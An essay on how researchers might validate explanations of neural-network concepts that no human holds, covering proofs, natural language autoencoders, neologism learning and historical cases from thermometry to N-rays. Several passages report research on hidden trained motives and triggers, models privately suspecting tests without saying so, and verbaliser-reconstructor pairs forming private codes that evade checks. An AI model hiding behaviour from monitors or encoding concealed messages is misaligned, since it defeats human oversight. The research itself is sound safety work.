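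A guarantee of 0% is still weak evidence against an explanation. The neurons in all 100 networks did treat cosets alike, as Stander and colleagues had said, but this observation is not specific enough to support a proof. Wu and colleagues also concede that somebody has to translate an informal explanation into a program, and that their coset program may be more pessimistic than necessary.

A short proof that guarantees high accuracy is strong evidence that the network contains the structure and uses it, because the program works from the actual weights and uses the worst case for everything the explanation omits. But the theorem is only about accuracy. The explanation is inferred from it, because such a short proof would be very unlikely to succeed if the structure were absent, and a different explanation might allow an equally good proof.

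A proof of this kind can also show that a structure tracks some condition, if the condition has a formal definition, but it can't validate a description in English. The program would return the same percentage if one replaced every technical term in Wu and colleagues' explanation with a nonsense word.

### Larger models

The method is hard to extend from these toy networks to a real language model because people had to write each proof by hand and small errors build up.

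The second is more serious. If the explanation is slightly wrong about each layer, the proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) writes the limit on the error after layer *l* as

εₗ = *K*ₗ · εₗ₋₁ + *e*ₗ

where *e*ₗ is the new error at that layer and *K*ₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify an error it receives. Suppose each layer adds 0.01 and can at most double what comes in. After ten layers the limit is about 10.2, a thousand times the error from one layer. In a real network most of the errors might cancel, but a proof cannot assume so without a reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, and suggest settling for arguments about typical errors. That may be the only practical course, but it gives up the certainty that made proof attractive.

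The 2026 paper mainly addresses the first obstacle. It uses a *crosscoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The paper gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, so nobody has to devise a new proof for each model. The recipe does not use names for the features, and a method for foreign concepts would have to work without them.

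The proof is simplest if one feature dominates each neuron on each input. In ordinary crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of the total. The researchers raised this to 80% by penalising interactions during training, which increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%. Even so, they could get informative guarantees only for single layers of one type. The errors for the whole model are too large for the guarantee to be informative, and they describe the procedure as "not yet practically applicable to large models".

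### Proofs that nobody can take in

Many mathematicians would object that a proof can be correct without explaining anything. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on AI in mathematics, calls accuracy without interpretation an oracle and adds that "an oracle is not mathematics".

The argument goes back to the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand configurations. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that no mathematician could survey the whole proof, so accepting it meant relying on something like an experiment. William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), thought that mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well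 as know that it was, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about correctness.

Tymoczko's complaint is about how reliable the evidence is, and proof checkers have largely dealt with it. Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four colour theorem in 2005, so people now have to trust only a small, well-studied program. Thurston's complaint still applies, because a checker makes people more certain of a proof without giving them any more insight.

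*Ken Kunen* (2011), a survey of one mathematician's work, has a compact example of what is missing. A *group* is a system with a multiplication that obeys a few simple laws, such as the one formed by the rearrangements of five objects. William McCune showed that a single equation can replace all these laws:

[*w*((*x*⁻¹*w*)⁻¹*z*)][(*yz*)⁻¹*y*] = *x*

Every group satisfies this equation, which is easy to check: the first bracket simplifies to *xz* and the second to *z*⁻¹, so their product is *x*. Deriving the usual group laws from the equation alone is much harder. According to the survey, machine proofs of this kind are usually not conceptual, and it urges people who use such tools to look for a proof that humans can follow whenever that is reasonable.

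Thurston's complaint matters less for validating an explanation of a network than it does in mathematics, because a compact proof comes with a separate explanation, which the program uses to build its idealised network. Wu and colleagues' explanation takes a few pages and a reader can learn it, though nobody would want to read the record of the program's arithmetic. The method also penalises the least illuminating proof, which runs through every input, for its length. If the explanation itself used concepts that no human holds, a short proof could certify it without anyone understanding it. Whether it would then count as an explanation depends on whether explanations have to be understandable.

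The AI-written proofs of 2026 raise the same issue on a much larger scale. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain formulas. For a table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both formulas are longer but still differ only in their signs. Fast methods exist for the determinant, but the theorem implies that, over ordinary numbers, no method using only additions and multiplications is comparably fast for the permanent.

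*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. People helped only with the presentation. Within four hours, OpenAI released its own proof, which took a different route and had about 440,000 lines. Claude's proof is a clear case of proof standing in for recognition. Lean had accepted every step before any human mathematician checked the argument, so certifying the steps did not depend on whether they looked natural to anyone.

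*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that Lean confirms the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to read that statement and its definitions to see whether they express what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. For example, it would be false to state that the permanent is hard to compute in every number system. In systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Claude's theorem covers those systems too, and has to use a different formula for them.

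Mathematicians can do this reading because they had the concept of the permanent long before there was a proof about it. A concept that no human holds has no earlier meaning to compare a formal definition with. Researchers could define it as the set of inputs on which the activation of a structure in the network exceeds some value. The definition would then match the concept exactly, and they could prove what the network does whenever the structure is active. But to prove anything informative about what the structure tracks, they would need a second definition that didn't mention the structure, and someone or something would have to find it.

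## The view that AI systems can describe and check the concept for us

An AI system might be able to find that second definition. People can't describe what a foreign structure tracks because they don't draw the distinction themselves, but another model might draw it. Language models trained on much the same text may share some concepts, and a copy of the model under study has exactly the same ones. A model can also read far more examples than a person can, so it might find a pattern that people miss, describe it in ordinary words and test that description on thousands of new cases.

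Describing a concept and checking the description are different tasks. An AI system that describes a concept can make mistakes as long as something catches them, just as it doesn't matter how someone found a proof once Lean has accepted it. Whatever checks the description has to reject false ones, even when they are fluent. AI systems are already useful for describing concepts, but there is much less evidence that they are good at checking descriptions.

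### Turning activations into text

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activation as input and answers questions about it, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answers. For example, they instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record activations from the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about that conversation. Nobody can train an oracle this way on a concept that no human holds, because nobody can write the answers. The question also hints at an answer, so if someone asks whether a model represents a user as Russian, the oracle can guess that it does.

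Anthropic's *natural language autoencoder* needs neither questions nor answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one as follows:

1. Run the target model on some text and record the activation *h* at one token, in one layer. For the main Claude autoencoders, this layer is about two-thirds of the way through the model. Scale *h* to length 1.
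2. Give *h* to the *verbaliser*, a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and *h* takes the place of one word in that prompt. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages.
3. Give only this text to the *reconstructor*, a second copy of the target model that stops at the layer from which *h* came. The reconstructor turns the text into a guess at the activation, *ĥ*.
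4. Calculate the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that lead to small errors.

The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

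An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than one that ignores the text, and 1 means it is perfect. The Claude autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The remaining 20–40% might be noise, information that the verbaliser hasn't learned to express, or information that words can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this last possibility, and mention that a model may be unable to describe the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into it. A foreign concept could also be in the unexplained part, and the score would not reveal it.

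Training from unmodified copies of the target model doesn't work well, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. They show Claude Opus 4.5 the beginning of a text and ask it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text breaks off. They then train the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

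The error in step 4 doesn't depend on whether the text is readable or true. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from its writing style keep the descriptions in English.

### Testing the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by steering. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and replaced related words, such as "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though steering worked only about half the time.

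The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may simply have made that word more likely. In a second test that avoided this problem, the researchers asked Claude for a random odd number but gave it a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised. Steering with this edit produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

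Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second test as evidence that the description captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the steering vector carries the meaning of the edit and Claude responds much as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The weaker reading seems right, because the reconstructor turns text into activations and could produce a useful steering vector even if the original description had been inaccurate.

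Better evidence comes from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before Claude began writing in it, often before the prompt gave any plausible clue. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples. Their prediction was about the training data, so the autoencoder's training could not have made it come true.

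Autoencoders also helped in an auditing contest where an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive that researchers trained into a version of Claude. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with an autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. All these tests involve familiar ideas such as rhymes, rewards and Russian, so people could tell what to look for.

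Individual claims in the descriptions are much less reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compare the claims with the text Opus 4.6 had been reading. It found support for 64% of claims about the text's theme, 28% of those about particular people or things, and 24% of those about details. A passage on Korean royal records might lead to a description that names the right dynasty but also a king who isn't in the passage. A claim that goes beyond the text may still be true of the activation, which may encode a guess about what comes next. But the invented quotations in many descriptions are confabulations.

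### False descriptions that reconstruct well

In 2026, researchers tested how much the warm start matters. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's normal summaries. For the other, they told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but entirely false. Claude then judged how many of each autoencoder's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

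| | Normal start | False start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the autoencoder that started with false claims reconstructed almost as well as the normal one, although more than 99% of its claims were still false. Training made the normal autoencoder's claims less truthful.

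One likely reason is that the false statements still contained some truth. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it made up everything else. When the researchers kept only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which is about that last word, the autoencoder still reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims can also carry information. For instance, Claude claimed that a Latin American textile art came from medieval Portuguese fishing villages, and a reconstructor could learn that Claude invents claims like this when the text is about textiles.

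Training removes words that carry no information. The researchers ran another version in which every summary ended by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser dropped this sentence within the first 100 of 780 training steps, presumably because it was the same for every activation and took up some of the limited space.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for the same model. Even the normal autoencoder's explanations were true far less often than those of the autoencoder for Opus 4.6, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower FVE, 0.61, which further suggests that an autoencoder can reconstruct better even when its explanations are less often true.

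*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in these autoencoders' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Yet a language model given only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates more than 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three models, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved.

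One of their examples shows how a description can be both informative and false. The source text gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart. The description gave three different names for him, all wrong, but it still conveyed that the text was revealing a person's real name, which may be most of what the reconstructor needed.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much reconstruction depends on such specifics by changing 1,517 claims to false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true proportion is probably higher, because the method also missed many claims about content known to be in the activation. Still, the score seems to depend mostly on the gist, since paraphrasing a description did little harm while hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction.

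Šekrst and Geld explain that this is not surprising because a description can identify something without being true of it. "The man in the red hat who stole my bicycle" may lead the police to the right man even if he stole nothing. Suppose the verbaliser writes that a state is active on apologetic words such as "sorry", and that it reflects the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first half of this description may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If someone replaced the second half with a false account, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. For a concept that no human holds, people most need to know the second half, but reconstruction doesn't test whether it is true.

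True claims may raise the score slightly more than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewarded closeness to the topic. Neither comparison included claims about how the model was using the information.

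They suggest a way of testing those claims that takes little effort. A researcher edits the part of a description about what a state does, then runs the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. If the result doesn't change, the score is no evidence for that part. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two results and check whether its behaviour changes as expected from the claim. This improves on reconstruction alone, but somebody still has to work out what behaviour to expect, which is difficult when the concept is unfamiliar.

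The method can have problems even with a familiar concept if nobody can observe what the concept describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions showed this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 evaluations Claude never wrote about it. The signs became more common when the researchers steered Claude towards awareness of testing, and tended to become rarer when they made the prompts more realistic. These results are good evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only tracked artificial-looking prompts would have behaved the same way.

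Anthropic advises people to read the descriptions for themes and to corroborate them by other methods before fully trusting them. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the need for tools that turn activations into text is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already uses these tools as a basis for monitoring its models, but in December 2026 its interpretability team judged them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

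### Asking a model to define a new word

Another approach is to give the concept a word and ask the model what the word means. The made-up word for answers that Gemma scored highly was an early example. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed the method and added a test of the definitions:

1. Train the new word on questions that end with a request for this kind of answer, followed by suitable answers.
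2. Ask the model for synonyms of the word, or ask what such answers are like.
3. Replace the word in the original request with one of these definitions, and see whether the model behaves in the same way. Hewitt and colleagues call this *plug-in evaluation*.

They score each definition by how much of the gap it closes between the model's ordinary behaviour and the training examples:

score = (result with the definition − ordinary result) / (result in the training examples − ordinary result)

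They trained one word on single-sentence answers. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. When they asked for synonyms, Gemma's list included "lack", which seemed to have little to do with brevity. But when they prompted Gemma with "give me a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8 sentences. By the formula, "lack" closed 65% of the gap between the ordinary answers and the training examples.

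The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, cutting the median length from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they have similar effects on models but seem unrelated to a human reader. For example, asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering.

Plug-in evaluation therefore doesn't require a definition to make sense to anyone, which is an advantage for testing foreign concepts. But a definition can pass and still teach people nothing. Someone who learned only that a concept means "lack" could get two models to give short answers, but would probably misunderstand the concept.

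Longer definitions worked better than synonyms. Gemma answered a questionnaire about each new word, and Gemini condensed the answers into a paragraph. Across seven concepts, these paragraphs closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the new words and 39% for the best synonyms. The test showed that some definitions were inadequate. For a word that made Gemma use "like" very often, the paragraph closed only 32% of the gap, compared with 103% for the word itself.

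A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate definition. One word stood for incorrect answers, and its paragraph scored 127%, higher than the word itself. But its instructions were to give random strings of characters, misspell words and perhaps refuse to engage. Those instructions produce bad answers, but someone who read them would not learn that the word meant incorrect answers. Comparing the answers as well as their scores would help to expose such differences.

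People had chosen all seven of these concepts, so they could recognise a poor definition. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to an unfamiliar concept. They used a new word for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. Few people could sort answers by that standard. Gemma's answers met it 67% of the time when the request used the new word, and 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead. The experiment measured whether the word could control Gemma's answers, not whether Gemma could define the word.

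### Who checks the checker

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on Claude at nearly every stage. Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for the warm start, copies of Opus 4.6 wrote and decoded the descriptions, and Haiku 4.5 judged whether the claims were true. If a second model has to check the judge, a third may have to check the second, and so on. People can stop this regress by grading a sample themselves when the concept is familiar, but not when no human holds it. Two of the researchers did this for a familiar concept when they graded 186 descriptions for signs that Claude suspected a test, and they agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time.

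Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each checker misses 10% of false descriptions. Two checkers with unrelated weaknesses will both miss only 1%. But if half of each checker's misses come from a weakness that all such models share, they will all miss the same 5%, however many we add. Models that learned from similar text, or from one another's output, could easily share weaknesses. The "lack" example shows how agreement can mislead. If Gemma had defined its new word as "lack" and Gemini had checked the definition by plugging it in, Gemini would have confirmed it. Their agreement would have shown that the two models share an association, but not what the association was.

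Independent checkers can still detect some kinds of failure. Dingeto trained autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor relied on. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen that verbaliser's output, the proportion of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

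Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. These tests are good at detecting codes that depend on exact wording, but would probably miss the kind that Dingeto found. If "mirror" regularly stands for "lamp", a French translation will still mention a mirror. Swapping in a new reconstructor would reveal the code, because the new one hasn't learned it. But if every model trained on similar text misread an activation in the same way, the swap wouldn't reveal the error.

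A measurement that doesn't depend on another model's evaluation is a more reliable way to end the regress. Dingeto tried this by training the target model so that a simple linear probe could read certain facts from its activations. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still distinguished lies from true claims with an AUC of 0.95. Without this training, the AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Researchers must choose and label the facts in advance, so the method can check claims about the familiar content around a foreign concept but not claims about the concept itself.

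Researchers could also estimate how often a checker misses errors by planting some. They could train a model on an artificial distinction defined by a rule they wrote, corrupt some descriptions of it, and count how many of those the checker rejected. A checker that failed this test would not deserve trust on a real foreign concept. Passing would be weaker evidence, since the artificial distinction might be much easier to describe.

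### Translating between a model's concepts and ours

Training can reward a model for descriptions that people find convincing instead of accurate ones. In 2021 the non-profit Alignment Research Center called this the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's activations might represent the theft, even though the camera image looks normal.

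Suppose researchers train a *reporter* to read the system's activations and report whether the diamond is still there. They can label only the training cases where people can tell what happened. On those cases, a reporter that translates what the system represents would do as well as one that predicts what a person looking at the evidence would believe. Their answers would differ only where people would be fooled, and those cases have no reliable labels.

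The warm start for a natural language autoencoder carries a similar risk. It teaches the verbaliser to write what Claude would guess from reading the text, which may not be what the activation encodes. Training on reconstruction then adds a signal that doesn't depend on anyone's guesses, which is a real improvement over training on labels alone. But in the false-start experiment, that signal hardly made the descriptions more accurate.

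Translation is even harder if the system doesn't divide the world as people do. It might have no structure that represents "the diamond is in the vault", only several structures for things that are usually true when it is. An honest reporter would then have to decide which of these to count as a yes in unusual cases, such as when someone has replaced half of the diamond. If no human holds the concept, no single human question corresponds to it, so the reporter has to describe it by combining several familiar ideas. Readers may not be able to tell whether the description is a good approximation.

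In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed *debate*, a way for people to judge claims they could not assess alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. The researchers hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one, because an opponent only has to find one flaw and show it to the judge.

This could work quite well for claims about what a structure tracks. One system proposes that structure 907 is active on sentences that meet a written condition. An opposing system searches for a sentence that meets the condition but leaves the structure inactive. The judge then runs the model on that sentence and checks whether the structure is active, which doesn't require understanding the concept.

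The judge must still be able to tell whether the sentence meets the condition. That is easy if the condition is a program. But if it is an English description that extends familiar words to an unfamiliar distinction, the two systems can disagree about what the words mean, and the judge may be unable to tell which is right. Debate also won't expose an error that both systems share, since neither would raise it.

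## The view that no single test suffices, drawn from how science validated new concepts

Scientists dealt with shared errors long before AI systems could check one another. They have repeatedly had to decide whether to accept a new concept of something they couldn't observe directly. In many cases they accepted it because several tests agreed, and the tests relied on such different assumptions that they were unlikely to share a mistake.

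The same argument applies to neural networks, where each kind of test has a known flaw. A flexible alignment map can pass any interchange test, a simulator can predict well without using the explanation, and a false description can still help to rebuild an activation. But if a wrong explanation passes one test because of that test's flaw, there is no particular reason to expect it to pass the others. Researchers could therefore validate a foreign concept by using several tests that fail in different ways.

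### Temperature before a theory of temperature

Around 1800, people had thermometers but no accepted theory of what thermometers measured. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, explains why this was a problem. A thermometer shows the height of a liquid, and its maker needs a rule for turning height into temperature but can't test that rule without already knowing the temperature. The choice of liquid also matters. If makers mark melting ice as 0 and boiling water as 100 and divide the space between them evenly, then when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26.

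In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to choose the best liquid for thermometers by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water. He thought the mixture's temperature must be exactly halfway between the two, which was 40 degrees on his scale. The mercury thermometer came closest, at 38.6, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7. But De Luc had assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, and John Dalton, who held a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption.

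Henri Victor Regnault made more progress in the 1840s by assuming less. He required only *comparability*, meaning that thermometers of the same type must agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the glass.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 150.4 | 149.8 |
| 250 | 253.0 | 250.1 |
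| 350 | 360.5 | 354.0 |

Two air thermometers with different densities of air stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. This test needed no theory of heat, only the principle that a thing can't have two temperatures at once. The philosopher Mariam Thalos argues more generally that certifying a quantity as measurable comes before theorising about it, though not necessarily in time. Researchers can do something similar for a foreign concept by using several separately trained tools to find a structure, then checking whether its values match across tools on the same inputs.

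Comparability is a weak requirement, however, because an instrument that is consistently wrong still meets it. Two types of instrument could also each meet it and still disagree with each other. Regnault tried another gas and found that, at about 320 degrees, its readings were almost three degrees below those of air. He also used mercury thermometers for a small correction inside his air thermometer, although he had discredited them at high temperatures. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* concludes that he had no final proof and relied on a trained judgement that the agreement was close enough to build on.

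Agreement between different types of instrument is stronger evidence. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. According to the NYU notes, Chang thinks the methods of Wedgwood's critics were each as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

### Perrin's routes to Avogadro's number

By 1900 chemists had used the idea of atoms for a century, but some scientists still doubted that atoms existed. If atoms existed, 32 grams of oxygen had to contain a definite number of molecules, called *Avogadro's number*. The theory of gases put it between 40 × 10²² and 120 × 10²². In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, Perrin (1926) said that this estimate could not convince people because it relied on doubtful assumptions. He thought they would be convinced if "entirely different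 paths" led to the same value.

One of his own paths started from the fact that air gets thinner with height:

1. In oxygen, the density halves with every 5 kilometres of height. For heavier molecules it would halve over a shorter distance, in inverse proportion to their weight.
2. Perrin suspended tiny resin grains of equal size in water. They settled into a miniature atmosphere whose density halved every 6 thousandths of a millimetre.
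3. Five kilometres is about 830 million times that distance. So each grain, after allowing for its buoyancy, weighed about 830 million times as much as an oxygen molecule.
4. He knew the weight of a grain from its size and density. This gave him the weight of a molecule, and so the number of molecules in 32 grams.

The table lists most of the values in his lecture.

| Route | Avogadro's number (× 10²²) |
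| --- | --- |
| Thinning of resin grains with height | 68 |
| The same, in more concentrated suspensions | 62 |
| Chance variations in how crowded the grains are | 60 |
| How far grains drift | 64 |
| How far grains rotate | 65 |
| Blueness of the sky | 65 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 64 |
| Electric charge on specks of dust | 61 |
| Radioactivity | 62–70 |

If the first five methods had each returned a random number between 40 and 120, all five would have fallen within 8 of one another only about once in 2,200 tries. This calculation treats the methods as independent, but all five used Perrin's emulsions, so the results from other phenomena matter a great deal. Nearly all the values are also above the modern figure of 60.2, so their agreement determined the number less precisely than it seemed to.

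Coko emphasises in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* that the routes relied on different theories, and that most of the researchers worked at the same time without knowing one another's results, so they could not have adjusted their own to match. Perrin also looked into disagreements. Three scientists had tried and failed to confirm Albert Einstein's formula for how far grains drift, and Perrin himself doubted it until his own measurements supported it. His most careful value from drift was at first 69, but it fell to 64 after a colleague noticed that grains move more slowly near the wall of the container.

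Philosophers still disagree about what this established. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, argues that Perrin's achievement was to connect every quantity in the theory to measurements that agreed, not to prove that atoms are real. Perrin's models treated molecules as hard, perfectly elastic spheres, which physicists already had good reason to think was wrong, so the agreement can't have shown that the whole theory was true. But it did give strong evidence that matter consists of a definite number of separate particles, whatever they are like. Agreement among tests of a network might likewise show that a structure is real without showing what it encodes.

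Van Fraassen adds a condition, adapted from the philosopher Clark Glymour. Scientists usually need the theory itself to calculate values from their measurements, so they should make sure the measurements could have refuted it. Take the gas law *PV* = *RT*, where *R* is an unknown constant. If *P*, *V* and *T* are 2, 3 and 30 in one measurement and 3, 1 and 15 in another, both give *R* = 0.2. (Van Fraassen prints the inverse, 5.) If the second temperature had been 11, no value of *R* would have fitted both. Interchange tests with unrestricted alignment maps fail this condition.

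### A particle predicted from a symmetry

In 1961 Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman classified subatomic particles using SU(3), a set of transformations that mathematicians had studied independently of particle physics. The scheme implied that related particles come in groups of certain sizes, including 8, 10 and 27. Cheng's *On the prediction of the Omega minus baryon* explains that by 1962 physicists knew of nine particles that seemed to belong together. They formed rows of four, three and two, and each row differed from the last by one unit of a property called strangeness. A group of 27 would have included another particle that experiments had failed to find. The nine particles fitted better into a group of ten, with one place left unfilled.

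Gell-Mann predicted that a particle with strangeness −3 would fill the gap. He calculated its mass as 1685 MeV (a unit of mass for particles) and suggested a collision that might produce it. Physics Today's *Omega minus* (1964) reported the discovery of a particle with strangeness −3, charge −1 and a mass of 1686 ± 12 MeV. According to Time's *The Eightfold Way*, it appeared in two photographs out of 100,000.

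This case only partly supports the view that many tests are necessary. A couple of photographs were persuasive because the prediction was so specific that a false theory would probably have got it wrong. The case also shows that a pattern can pass a demanding test before anyone can explain it. The theory that such particles consist of quarks appeared only in 1964, two years after the prediction. In a network, the equivalent test would be to find features arranged in a regular pattern with a gap, predict the direction and effects of the missing feature, and then look for it.

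Similar reasoning has failed for supersymmetry, which predicts a partner for every known particle. Experiments have found none. Cheng attributes the difference to prior evidence, since observed particles already filled nine of the ten places in Gell-Mann's pattern, whereas physicists introduced supersymmetry mainly for theoretical reasons.

### Psychological traits

Psychologists can often compare scores on a test with an independent criterion, such as later job performance for an aptitude test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to validate a test of a trait such as anxiety, for which no adequate criterion exists. Interpretability researchers have the same problem with a foreign concept.

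Cronbach and Meehl's answer was to place the trait in a *nomological network*, a set of claims about how the trait relates to other traits and to things people can observe. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* translates the term as "lawful network". If a questionnaire measures anxiety, for instance, scores should rise before an exam, fall after successful treatment, and have little to do with vocabulary. Each of these results would support both the questionnaire and the claims about anxiety, but none would be decisive.

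Researchers can build the same kind of network around a structure they can't interpret. They can predict which other structures activate it, which outputs change when they suppress it, and which plausible relations should be absent. The absent relations matter because a measure of general disruption, such as how unusual a text is, could correlate with almost everything.

The weakness of this approach is that a failed prediction doesn't show what is wrong. If anxiety scores don't rise before an exam, the questionnaire may be bad, the exam may have been easy, or the theory of anxiety may be mistaken. A researcher can keep a favourite concept by always blaming something else. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test their measures against such networks, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

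### N-rays and caloric

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He detected them by looking in the dark for a slight brightening of a faint spark or a glowing screen. Dozens of other scientists soon reported seeing the effect. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory, where an aluminium prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the reported positions of the rays did not change.

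The many confirmations of N-rays were weak evidence because nearly all of them relied on the eyes of people who expected to see a faint change. Several tests of a network can likewise share a weakness if they all start from the same autoencoder or use the same language model as judge. Wood's blind test would work well for foreign concepts because it doesn't require anyone to understand the concept being tested. The researcher should change either the proposed structure or a random direction, and withhold which one it was from the person or model measuring the effect.

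Caloric is a harder case because its successes were genuine. Many scientists around 1800 thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, whose particles repel one another. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace used this idea to derive the behaviour of gases. He argued that a gas with density ρ and an amount *c* of free caloric in each molecule has pressure and temperature

*P* = *K*₁ρ²*c*²  and *T* = *K*₂ρ*c*²

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are constants. Dividing one by the other gives *P* = (*K*₁/*K*₂)ρ*T*. Since density is inversely proportional to volume, this is the gas law, which is correct. Laplace also used the theory to correct Isaac Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which had been about 15% too low. But there is no such fluid.

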